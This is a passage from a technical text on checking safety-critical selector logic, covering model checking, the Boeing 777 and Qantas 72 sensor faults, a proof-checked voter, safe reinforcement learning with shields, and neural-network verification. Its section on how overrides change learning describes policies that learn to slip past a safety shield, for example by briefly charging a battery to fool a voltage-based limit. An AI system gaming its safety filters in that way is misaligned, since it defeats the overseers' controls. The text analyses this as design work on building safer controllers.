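Tests 2 to 5 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and each reverses the result. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes $2^n$, so the method remains practical for decisions with many conditions.

Its weakness is that it measures only the code that exists. If the programmer forgot the latch, the decision would have only three conditions, and tests 1 to 4 would give a perfect score. Test 5 would exist only if somebody had derived it from the requirement that a latched source stays out. The tests also don't have to run in a realistic order, so five isolated tests can score 100% without ever latching the diesel out through three failed starts.

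### Searching a model of the logic

*Model checking* avoids the rapid growth in the number of sequences by examining states instead. The simplified selector stores only the number of failed starts since the last successful start or reset. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 3 means latched. With 32 possible inputs in each of the four states, the selector has 4 × 32 = 128 possible transitions.

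The engineer writes a model of these transitions and a property it must satisfy, such as "a latched source stays out until staff reset it". The model checker then works as follows:

1. It begins in the initial state, with no failed starts.
2. It applies all 32 inputs and records any state it has not seen before.
3. It repeats this from each new state until no more appear.
4. If a transition violates the property, it prints the sequence of inputs that led there, called a *counterexample*.

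If the search ends without a counterexample, the property holds for sequences of any length, because every step is one of the same 128 transitions. A tester who can't see inside the device can't draw this conclusion, because the device might store state the tester doesn't know about.

The model can be extended with a sixth input, a restart of the selector's own computer. To check the latch property, it also needs a separate marker that the latch sets and only staff can clear. The model then has at most 4 × 2 × 64 = 512 transitions. If the programmer kept the count of failed starts in memory that is lost when the power goes off, the search returns a counterexample with five steps. The engine fails to start three times, the computer restarts, and the diesel then appears valid while the grid and battery are not. The selector connects the theatres to an engine it had already rejected. None of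 the trillion eight-step sequences in the earlier table includes this case, because restarting was not an input.

The number of states in a realistic model grows quickly. A timer for the grid's five-minute return delay has about 3,000 possible values if it advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. The battery's charge, recorded to the nearest kilowatt-hour, has 251, so the two together have about 750,000 combinations before the model includes anything else. Model checkers can handle far larger numbers, but engineers usually have to simplify continuous measurements, and a coarse model can hide an error that depends on exact values. A neural network with continuous inputs is even harder to check and needs different methods.

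In 2003, Samar Dajani-Brown and three colleagues applied model checking to a three-sensor aircraft *voter*, a component that compares redundant sensors and produces one value from them. They analysed a formal model of the voter and did not generate the software from it, so their results apply to an aircraft only if its installed software behaves like the model.

### The Boeing 777 upset of 2005

A Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth on 1 August 2005 encountered a sequence much like the hospital counterexample. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the fault lay in the unit that supplies motion and air data to the flight computers and the autopilot. The unit contained six accelerometers, and its software was meant to exclude any that failed. The error took four years to have an effect:

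1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Failed accelerometers mostly output zero, but this one could still produce high values. The software excluded it.
2. The unit restarted, as it did whenever the aircraft's electrical system was shut down and switched on again. The failure was still recorded in maintenance memory, but the start-up software didn't read that record, so it no longer treated accelerometer 5 as failed.
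3. On 1 August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it, as intended, and began using accelerometer 5 again.

The aircraft was climbing steadily through about 36,500 feet when the vertical acceleration reported by the unit went from a normal value of about 1 g to −2.3 g within a fraction of a second. The unit did not mark the data as invalid. The nose pitched up to about 18 degrees and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The autopilot's protections against flying too fast and too slowly activated at the same time. The crew disconnected the autopilot, flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

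The error had been present in every version of the software. Other functions suppressed its effect in version 3, but a revision in December 1998, intended to make the unit easier to repair, changed those functions and exposed the error again. Passing tests on version 3 would therefore have been weak evidence that version 4 worked correctly, even if nobody had changed the faulty lines.

Boeing and the unit's manufacturer had tested all the features of the navigation software during certification. No test combined an accelerometer failing at a high value, a restart, and a second large failure while the first accelerometer was still producing high values. The ATSB explains that the tests followed the original requirements, which did not identify these conditions. Structural coverage might not have helped either, because nobody had written the necessary start-up check.

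Experience in service also looked reassuring. The manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had reported faulty output, because the failed accelerometers had not produced similarly high values. A tester who modelled each accelerometer as simply "working" or "failed" would not have distinguished those four cases from the Perth case.

One safeguard that did work was a form of *mid-value selection* in the 777's main flight computer. Mid-value selection usually takes the middle of three values, so that a single wild reading can't become the output. For readings of 1.0, 1.1 and −2.3, the result is 1.0. The 777's version compared the main unit's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and limited the values the computer used. Boeing had included it to moderate faulty outputs from the main unit. Analysis and testing during development then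 indicated that such outputs could not occur, and engineers judged the function unnecessary, but Boeing kept it. On the flight from Perth, it reduced the initial pitching and, according to the ATSB, prevented a more severe upset.

Boeing could have removed the function on the basis of an analysis that seemed sound but was wrong, because it covered the unit as its designers understood it and didn't account for the hidden error. This is a reason to keep a simple, independent limit on a selector's output even after the selector has been proved correct. The limit is one more component that can fail or reject a good value, but it doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the proof.

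Four weeks after the upset, American regulators ordered operators to go back to version 3. The manufacturer then developed version 8 and tested it by making several internal components fail, restarting the unit and checking every output. It also reviewed the rest of the software for similar weaknesses and found none.

### A voter with a machine-checked proof

In a *machine-checked proof*, a program verifies every step of a mathematical argument about the logic. The proof does not have to examine states one by one, as a model checker does, so it can cover any number of sensors and any range of values. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection of a Control System* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) presents an aircraft sensor voter built this way with the Rocq proof checker. "Correct by construction" means that the voter's definition includes proofs of its required properties,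 and Rocq accepts the definition only when those proofs are complete.

The voter receives a value and a self-reported health status from each sensor in every cycle. A healthy sensor can differ from the true value by up to δ, so two healthy sensors can differ from each other by up to 2δ. Let k be the largest number of sensors that could be wrong in the present cycle while still reporting good health. If a sensor's reading x differs by more than 2δ from at least k + 1 others, at least one of those others must be healthy. Call its reading h and the true value T. Then

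$$|x - T| \;\geq\; |x - h| - |h - T| \;>\; 2\delta - \delta \;=\; \delta$$

and the sensor with reading x must be faulty. For example, let δ = 1 and k = 1, with readings of 100, 101 and 108. The third reading differs by more than 2 from both others, so the voter marks it as faulty.

Sometimes no method can determine which sensors are faulty. For example, if k = 2 and four sensors form two pairs that disagree widely, either pair could be the faulty one. The voter needs 2k + 1 sensors reporting good health to classify every sensor, and AP and colleagues prove that no method can always do this with fewer. If the voter can't classify a sensor, it marks the sensor as possibly faulty.

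The voter uses one sensor as its preferred source. If that sensor has a brief fault, the voter repeats the last good value and reports how many cycles old it is. After a set number of consecutive suspect cycles, it permanently isolates the sensor and switches to a healthy one. Because the voter changes source only after an isolation, each source stays in use for at least that many cycles, which gives the voter a built-in dwell time.

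The researchers proved 16 requirements, including that the voter outputs only values it has classified as healthy, that an isolated sensor stays isolated in all future cycles, and that a repeated value never exceeds a fixed age. Even a value classified as healthy can be up to 3δ from the true value, because readings with errors in the same direction can agree with one another. Rocq checked the proofs in about 23 seconds on a laptop and generated 362 lines of OCaml code. Because this code comes directly from the definition that the proof covers, the gap between model and program is narrower than in the 2003 study.

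These guarantees depend on assumptions about faults. No more than a set number of non-isolated sensors may malfunction in the same cycle, and enough must remain free of permanent faults. The sensors must be synchronized, and the hardware connecting them to the voter must not fail. The proof also excludes *Byzantine faults*, in which a component can behave arbitrarily, for instance by sending different values to different receivers. If one lightning strike affected more sensors than the designer had allowed for, the theorem would no longer apply to the aircraft.

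The requirement that isolated sensors stay isolated covers only the step from one cycle to the next, with the sensors' status carried over in the voter's stored data. Proving it therefore does not rule out a failure like the 777's. The voter's initial state has no isolated sensors, so if a loss of power erased the stored data and the voter restarted from that state, a sensor it had isolated the day before would return to use, at least until it had again been suspect for the set number of cycles. To protect against this, a designer must save the status in permanent memory, add restarts to the model and prove the requirement again.

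### Qantas flight 72 and the timing of faults

The dangerous sequence took four years on the 777, while on Qantas flight 72 it depended on spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The A330's computers held a remembered angle of attack, which FlightGlobal describes as the most recent valid value, for the same 1.2 seconds.

A simplified rule shows how a single spacing can have this effect. Suppose a computer samples the angle every 0.1 seconds. If a reading deviates from the others, the computer holds the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepts the next reading without comparing it. A second spike 0.5 seconds after the first is ignored because it falls inside the hold. A second spike after two seconds starts a new hold. But a spike exactly 1.2 seconds after the first arrives as the hold ends, and the computer uses it.

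If a tester tried every spacing from 0.1 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.1, 49 of the 50 tests would pass. A tester who chose a few typical spacings would probably see no failure. A model checker would need to track only the stage of the hold, which has 13 possible values, and whether the current reading is a spike. It would have just 26 transitions to search and would soon find the failing pattern. Airbus's real algorithm was more complicated, but this kind of search is well suited to it if the model allows a unit to produce several short spikes. If the engineers had assumed that a faulty unit either fails permanently or recovers, the search would also have missed the problem.

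The official investigation shows how little could be learned by waiting for the fault to appear. The ATSB found the algorithm generally very effective and knew of only this one case, in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, in which the limitation caused a pitch-down command. The data unit's spikes were also unusual, and investigators concluded that a rare type of trigger had probably combined with a marginal weakness in the hardware of the unit's processor, according to FlightGlobal. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

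With three sensors and only one faulty, the 2025 voter would keep such spikes from reaching the output, because it compares every new reading with the others, including the first reading after a repeated value. But its count of suspect cycles returns to zero whenever the sensor recovers, so a sensor that sent a short spike every 1.2 seconds might never reach the limit for isolation and could stay in service for the whole flight. The proofs allow this because the requirements define a permanent fault as an unbroken run of suspect cycles. Whether that is acceptable depends on the aircraft, and a designer could add a second limit on the number of spikes in an hour.

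### Live transfer tests

Proofs and simulations rely on assumptions about how the equipment behaves. The hospital's calculation that power returns within 0.2 seconds depends on the switch moving in 0.1 seconds, and the plan for the diesel depends on the engine usually starting in about 15 seconds. Hospital staff therefore also test the installed system periodically by interrupting the grid supply and watching the system transfer the load. Such a test can reveal a flat starter battery, a sticking contactor, a delay that someone changed during maintenance, or a critical load that has grown beyond 500 kW.

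What a test covers depends on how it simulates the failure. A test button that sends a "grid failed" signal to the selector bypasses the voltage sensor, so it won't show whether the 85% threshold works. Opening the breaker that feeds the switch also tests the sensor, but the voltage drops to zero at once, so failures in which it falls slowly or wavers remain untested.

The length of the test also matters. Under the hospital's rule, when a full battery is carrying the critical load, the diesel starts after 18 minutes and takes over the load after 24. A ten-minute test would never start the engine, although the record might still show a successful transfer. A test long enough to include the diesel leaves the battery nearly empty, so the hospital would lack its fastest backup if a real outage followed soon afterwards. Staff can reduce this risk by keeping the engine running, ready to take the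 load, until the battery has recharged, though the theatres might still lose power briefly while the switches moved.

Evidence from successful tests also accumulates slowly. Suppose the diesel has started in 36 monthly tests in a row. If each test is independent and resembles a real outage, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the chance of a failed start is below about 8%, since $0.92^{36} \approx 0.05$. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 successes in a row, or about 25 years of monthly tests.

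The number of tests matters less for errors in the logic, because the same sequence should produce the same error each time. Staff need to choose the right sequence, and they can adapt one from the 777. While the grid supplies the building, they simulate three failed starts to latch the diesel, switch the selector's computer off and on again, and check that the diesel is still latched.

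## Training a policy to respect a priority order

A learned policy contains no written priority order, so its designers must either train it to follow the order or add a component that blocks actions that violate it. They usually start by changing the reward.

### The price of an empty battery

Suppose the hospital's policy can save 5 euros a day by selling the battery's charge every evening. If the grid then fails, the theatres lose power until the diesel generator starts, and the reward formula subtracts a penalty P. With an outage probability of p per day, draining the battery costs pP a day on average, so the penalty deters the policy only if

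$$pP > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad P > \frac{5}{p}$$

If the grid fails on one such evening in a thousand, the penalty must exceed 5,000 euros for training to discourage the behavior. If it fails on one in a million, the penalty must exceed 5 million euros, even though the harm to patients is the same in both cases.

Even a sufficient penalty lets the policy break the priority order when doing so saves enough money. With a penalty of 6,000 euros and one outage in a thousand days, draining the battery incurs an average penalty of 6 euros a day. The policy will leave the battery alone on ordinary days but sell its charge on a day when the energy is worth 50 euros. To set a penalty that rules out every such sale, the designer would have to know the largest saving the policy could make and the smallest probability of harm that should still deter it.

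### What large penalties do to learning

A training program isn't given p. It estimates the average result of each action from simulated days, and rare, enormous penalties make that estimate very poor. At one outage in a million days, a training run of 100,000 days has about a 90% chance of containing no outage. The penalty then never appears in the run, and the policy learns to drain the battery. If one outage occurs, its penalty of 5 million euros exceeds the 500,000 euros that draining could have saved over the whole run. The program then lowers the probability of every action taken shortly before the outage, including harmless ones.

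The standard deviation of the daily penalty is about $P\sqrt{p}$. At the break-even penalty this equals $5/\sqrt{p}$, which is 158 euros at one outage in a thousand days and 5,000 euros at one in a million. Averaging over N days divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$, so it takes about a thousand days in the first case, and a million in the second, to reduce the random error to the size of the 5-euro saving.

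A designer can reduce the noise by simulating more outages. One outage in a hundred days with a penalty of 500 euros gives the same average loss of 5 euros a day, with a standard deviation of only 50 euros. But the designer must then correct for everything else that outages affect, such as fuel use and battery wear. Otherwise, the policy will suit a hospital that loses grid power three or four times a year, rather than one with the real, lower outage rate.

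Large penalties can also make a policy worse at its main task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to visit coloured regions of a small grid in order, without hitting walls or staying too long on a bomb. The version trained with large penalties for unsafe moves never reached the highest reward, while a version without them did. This was only one small experiment, but its result is consistent with the arithmetic.

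### Limits and rankings instead of weights

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps safety out of the reward. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe it as optimising a reward for the task together with a separate cost for safety. If $r_t$ is the reward at step t, $c_t$ the cost and d a limit, the problem is to

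$$\text{maximise } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the ways events could turn out. In the hospital, $c_t$ could be the critical energy that the system fails to deliver. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer then has to choose only the limit, which is easier to discuss with a hospital than a weight.

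However, the limit applies to an average. A policy allowed to lose 1 kWh a day on average can lose 1,000 kWh once in a thousand days, which leaves the critical load without power for two hours. A limit of zero would rule this out in theory, because the cost can't be negative. In practice, λ can then keep growing, which brings back the problem of large penalties, and the program still has to simulate outages to measure the cost.

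A *lexicographic objective* ranks the goals themselves. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only between words with the same first letter. Let $J_1(\pi)$ measure how reliably policy π supplies the critical load, and let $J_2(\pi)$ measure how much money it saves. The chosen policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} J_2(\pi), \quad \text{where} \quad \Pi_1 = \arg\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi)$$

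so the program compares savings only among policies that are equally best on reliability. This is the closest match to a strict order, and it can be too strict. A fuller battery is always slightly safer, so the best policy on the first goal may keep the battery full at all times and leave nothing for the second goal to decide. Estimates from simulation also contain noise, so two policies hardly ever tie. Designers can treat policies within a small tolerance as tied, which turns the problem back into a constrained one. They can also make the first goal a yes-or-no condition that many policies meet in full, such as never letting the charge fall below 100 kWh while the grid is up.

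*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-state example to show that some lexicographic problems have no best policy. In a hospital version, the first priority might be to test the diesel generator at some point, and the second to minimize the fuel bill, with later costs counting for less than present ones. Postponing the test by another month always lowers the discounted bill, but postponing it forever violates the first priority. Setting a deadline for the test removes the problem.

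Neither method guarantees anything about the network that training produces. The definitions describe an exact optimum for a particular model, and a trained network may fall short of it. Both methods also let the policy make mistakes during training, which matters if it trains on real equipment.

### Building a shield from a specification

A *shield* removes or replaces a policy's unsafe actions at every step, whatever the policy has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues show how a program can construct one automatically from a temporal-logic specification. Their example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. A policy opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little heating energy as possible. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and after each change the valve must keep its new position for at least three seconds, which is a dwell time. With $\mathbf{X}$ for "one second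 later", the rule for closing is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)$$

and the rule for opening has the same form. The construction has five steps:

1. A program translates the specification into an automaton, a set of states that tracks what the rules depend on, such as how long ago the valve moved.
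2. The designer supplies a coarse model of the tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The model says nothing about heating energy, which the policy has to learn about for itself.
3. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. Each second, the surroundings choose the flows and the controller chooses the valve position. The controller loses if it breaks a rule.
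4. The program removes the losing states, then every state from which the surroundings can force the controller into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
5. The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states under every flow in the model.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to its limit. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain away during the three seconds after it closes. Neither threshold is in the specification, and the program derived both in less than a second by planning ahead.

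A similar calculation gives the hospital a limit on selling energy. The diesel should start when the charge falls to 100 kWh, so the battery needs at least that much whenever the grid might fail. Suppose the policy makes a decision every 15 minutes and can sell at up to 200 kW. One decision to sell can drain 50 kWh, so the shield forbids selling when the battery holds less than 150 kWh. Otherwise the shield allows any trade. The limit is the same whether the grid fails once in a thousand days or once in a million, because the calculation doesn't use the outage probability.

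### Restricting choices or replacing them

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of permitted actions. A *post-shield* lets the policy choose freely, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. With 120 kWh in the battery, a pre-shield would offer the hospital's policy "charge" and "hold". If the policy chose "sell", a post-shield would send "hold" to the battery instead.

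A pre-shield requires a policy that can accept a changing list of options. A post-shield also works with a finished policy whose supplier won't allow changes, but the designer has to decide what replaces an unsafe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library for adding shields to standard training programs, and suggests replacing an unsafe action with a fixed harmless action, the least risky action, or the safe action that the policy values most.

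Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy rank several actions, and the post-shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. This matches the selection formula for sources, with safety as the validity condition, except that the policy sets the ranking. In one of their grid tasks, only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected found the best route.

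During training, the designer must also decide how to score an action that a post-shield has replaced. Suppose the shield replaces "sell" with "hold". If "sell" earns the same reward as "hold", training does not discourage the policy from choosing "sell". Penalizing "sell" discourages that choice but does not guarantee that the policy will stop making it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the post-shield in place after training in both cases.

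### The plant model behind the guarantee

A shield like the one for the tank guarantees that the system never breaks the specification, during training or afterwards, as long as the plant behaves in ways the model allows. If 3 litres a second flowed into the tank, the limit of 93 would be too high. The hospital's limit of 150 kWh fails if the critical load grows to 600 kW or the battery's gauge reads too high.

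The shield may also stop protecting the plant after such an event. Alshiekh and colleagues require the controller to work only in surroundings that match the model, so in their construction the controller wins the game as soon as the plant departs from the model, and every action after that counts as safe. A designer should therefore add a monitor that detects the mismatch and hands control to the fallback.

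Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that the model used to build a shield needs to include only which state changes are possible, not their probabilities. Their shields track every state the plant might be in, so they work even when the policy can't observe the full state. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model can include changes that never happen, which at worst makes the shield too cautious. If the rule also requires the system to reach a goal, the list of possible changes must be exact.

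Sometimes no action is completely safe. For those cases, Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\; m(s')$$

where $m(s')$ is the smallest probability of breaking the rule from the next state $s'$, assuming the safest possible behaviour from there on. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ, and if there are none it permits the least risky ones. This version does need probabilities, unless the designer replaces chance events with an opponent who always makes the worst move. The threshold also applies to each decision separately. With δ at 0.05, the value in the library's example, twenty independent decisions at the limit would give a 64% chance of at least one violation.

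The example looks only 15 steps ahead. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that with a short horizon, a policy can reach a state where every remaining action is risky because the trouble began beyond the horizon. Looking further ahead takes more computing time. In their tests on the computer game Snake, the calculation took less than a second for up to 17 steps, and the time grew exponentially after that.

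Pranger and Könighofer think that modelling is the main remaining obstacle for users of their library. A usable model of the hospital's battery fits in a paragraph, but modelling a car in traffic requires someone to decide what every other driver might do. A model that allows for everything could leave the car with no permitted action except standing still.

### How overrides change what a policy learns

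A shield also affects training, because the policy sees the results of the shield's actions and not always those of its own. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that the effect depends on the training method. *Q-learning*, a common method, looks for action values Q that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

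where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term with the maximum assumes that the policy's best next action will actually happen, even if an override would block it. A policy that satisfies this equation is therefore the best policy for a plant without overrides. It makes no attempt to avoid being overridden, and it doesn't learn to rely on the override either.

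Other methods do take overrides into account. *Evolution strategies* test whole policies and keep those with the highest reward, which favours policies that avoid reward-reducing overrides. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy can do this. It can steer the plant towards states where overrides are less restrictive, or it can choose actions that don't trigger overrides. *Sarsa* updates its values with the action that the plant actually carried out, which creates an incentive to steer towards states with less restrictive overrides.

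Suppose the hospital's shield estimates the battery's charge from its voltage, which reads slightly high just after charging. A policy trained with the second kind of method could learn to charge briefly before each sale, so that the shield permits sales it should block. It could learn this without understanding the shield, because the sequence earns more reward. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a policy learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained action filter.

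A method that ignores overrides avoids this problem, but it ignores damage to the equipment too, so it won't learn to avoid actions that break the battery's inverter. The proofs also describe the end of training, when the program has learned the value of every action. But if a shield always blocks an action, the program gets no experience of what that action does.

The Snake experiments show the effect of this gap. Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents, which use a neural network to estimate Q, for 270,000 steps in two-player Snake. Some agents trained without a shield, and others with a shield that blocked risky turns. Others trained with one of two "informed" shields, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. The strict one blocked turns with a collision risk above 1%, and the lenient one blocked only those above 50%. The table gives the number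 of wins in 1,000 games after training, for agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut off the opponent.

| Training | Wins with no shield in play | Wins with a shield in play |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield (1%) | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield (1%) | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield (50%) | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agents that had trained without one won most often and had fewer collisions. They had crashed many times in training and learned from it. Penalties for blocked actions narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a blocked turn comes several moves before the crash it would have caused, which makes the connection harder to learn. When tested with a shield, all four versions performed about equally well. The table doesn't give the spread between training runs, so the small differences in the last column may be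 due to chance, but the gap of 172 wins in the first two rows is less likely to be.

Carr and colleagues tried removing the shield gradually. Their agents had limited vision and learned six small grid tasks, such as crossing a room without meeting a patrolling robot. One version switched the shield off all at once. In another, the shield acted with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally experienced the result of an unsafe action. The table shows how many of 5,000 episodes contained a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

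| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the grid tasks, even the agents that lost their shield suddenly did better than those that never had one. This seems to contradict the Snake results, but the Snake agents had stopped learning when they played without their shield, while the grid agents kept learning after losing theirs. Rewards in the grid tasks were also rare, and the shield kept agents alive long enough to find them. Gradual removal worked far better than sudden removal, but it still left five violations. A hospital would also have no reason to switch off a working shield.

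Hamilton and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of training with *run-time assurance*, in which a trusted monitor and switch limit an untrusted controller during operation. They trained 880 agents using two learning algorithms, four types of override and several ways of penalising overridden actions. They used ten random seeds for each combination because the same algorithm can produce quite different policies from different starting points. They then tested every final policy 100 times, with and without the override.

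One study concludes that training with an override always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. The type of override that helped learning most switched to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set. The on-policy algorithm benefited more than the off-policy one. A well-designed reward was essential in every case, so an override can't make up for a reward that encourages the wrong behavior.

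Hamilton and colleagues also reran the code from earlier studies of safe training methods and found unequal comparisons. Some studies had given the safe method easier starting positions or tuned only its settings. When the researchers corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Results from a single task or a single training run, including some of those above, therefore deserve caution.

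The more recent *Learning When to Act* (2026) found a clear benefit from an override and its penalty. The policy chooses both a control command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits are better. Removing the override and penalty cut the average wait from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds when balancing a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a simulated quadrotor, which also strayed further from its target. The test removed both together, so their separate effects are unknown.

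### Training the selector itself

A learned policy can also choose when to switch controllers. Miller and colleagues trained neural networks to choose at each step between an untrusted controller and a safe one, in five simulated tasks where vehicles or aircraft follow a leader without hitting it. In one set of runs, the network received a point for every step on the untrusted controller and a large penalty for a collision.

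They also calculated how large the penalty must be. If the plant has n states and no randomness, the rewards are never negative and the largest reward for a single step is $r_{\max}$, then a penalty of

$$P = \frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

is enough. All the rewards a policy could ever collect add up to at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A fixed policy that ever reaches an unsafe state does so within n steps, because otherwise it would repeat the same safe states forever. The discount therefore shrinks the penalty by less than a factor of $\gamma^n$, and the penalty still outweighs everything else. If the best achievable total is zero or more, the policy that achieves it is safe and earns the most of any safe policy. If the total is negative, no safe policy exists.

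This solves the hospital's weighting problem in theory, but the penalty quickly becomes too large to use. In a plant with random events, the penalty must also be divided by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. For a model with 100 states and an outage probability of one in a million, the path's probability could be as low as $10^{-600}$. The penalty would then exceed the largest standard 64-bit floating-point number, which is about $10^{308}$.

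In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of an episode, 150 or 400 steps, which gives a penalty of about 420 or 1,490. They compared the learned selectors with a conventional method that calculates which states the vehicle could reach and switches if any are unsafe. They ran 100 random trials of each method on each task. The table shows how much of the time each method used the untrusted controller.

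| Task | Learned selector | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers at once | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither method had a safety violation, so the trials don't show that the learned selector is safer. Zero failures in 100 trials means only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. On the largest task, the learned selector took about 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 876 for the conventional method. In two of the five tasks, it used the untrusted controller less than the conventional method did, so training had not found the best policy there. The safety theorem applies only to the best policy, so it doesn't cover those two networks, and nobody proved that training found the best policy in the other three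 tasks.

The penalty also has no effect after training. To constrain the learned selector during operation, a designer can add a fixed rule that permits the untrusted controller only if the next state is in the *recoverable set*, the states from which the safe controller is guaranteed to keep the system safe. The selector then chooses only when the rule permits both controllers. Miller and colleagues prove that this rule is safe, using an argument that also underlies the Simplex architecture. They also show that the rule can forbid harmless choices, for example when the untrusted controller would pass briefly through a state that the safe controller couldn't handle.

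In the hospital, a rule of this kind would leave a learned selector with nothing to decide, because the priority table permits exactly one action in each situation and a shield built from it would overrule any other. The hospital would first have to relax the table, for example by letting either the grid or the battery carry the critical load while the battery holds at least 225 kWh. Fifteen minutes at 500 kW uses 125 kWh, leaving the 100 kWh needed to start the diesel in time.

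## Checking a trained policy against the order

Careful training makes a policy more likely to follow the priority order but does not guarantee it. To find out, engineers can freeze the weights and check the trained network itself.

### From a rule to a query

Suppose the hospital's learned policy is the selector. Its network reads the grid voltage, the battery's charge, the load, the electricity price and so on, and computes a score for each source. The system then connects the source with the highest score. If $s_G(x)$, $s_B(x)$ and $s_D(x)$ are the scores of grid, battery and diesel for an input x, the first line of the priority order becomes

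$$\text{for every } x \in X_G: \quad s_G(x) > s_B(x) \;\text{ and }\; s_G(x) > s_D(x)$$

where $X_G$ is the set of all inputs in which the grid is valid. Similar formulas cover the battery and the diesel. A *verifier* is a program that looks for a counterexample, here an input in $X_G$ for which another source scores at least as high as the grid. If it proves that there is none, the rule holds for every input in the set, including those nobody thought of testing.

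The set has to be exact, and most requirements are too vague when people first write them. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) starts with 14 requirements in English for a conventional controller. The first said that the controller must meet its "control objectives" under sensor faults. To make this precise, the researchers had to meet with the manufacturer and use details from its test cases, such as the size of the sensor error. One test case became three formal requirements. The hospital's tables already define "grid valid" exactly, but a condition like "the battery looks healthy" would need the same work.

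### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, the electricity price p and the battery's charge c, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. When the grid is valid, the network gives it a fixed score of 1.2. The battery's score is $h_1 + h_2$, where

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; p + c - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; p - c)$$

Each of these is a ReLU *neuron*, a common type that computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The rule holds if the battery's score always stays below 1.2.

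**Simple bounds.** Both sums lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs at most 1 and the battery's score is at most 2. That is above 1.2, so the verifier can't yet conclude anything. The bound is loose because $h_1$ reaches 1 only with a full battery and $h_2$ only with an empty one.

**Linear bounds.** The verifier can instead keep each bound as a formula in the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, $\max(0, z) \le (z+1)/2$, and therefore

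$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \frac{p+c}{2} + \frac{p-c+1}{2} \;=\; p + \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5$$

The charge cancels out, which makes the bound tighter, but 1.5 is still too high.

Each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its sum. The verifier can treat these cases separately.

| Case | Battery's score | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ off | $h_2$ | 1 |
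| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | $p + c - 1$ | 1 |
| Both on | $2p - 1$ | 1 |

The battery never scores more than 1, so the network selects the grid at every price and charge. If retraining lowered the grid's score to 0.9, the same calculation would produce a counterexample at the maximum price. There, $h_1 = c$ and $h_2 = 1 - c$, so the battery scores 1 whatever its charge, and the policy would run the theatres from the battery.

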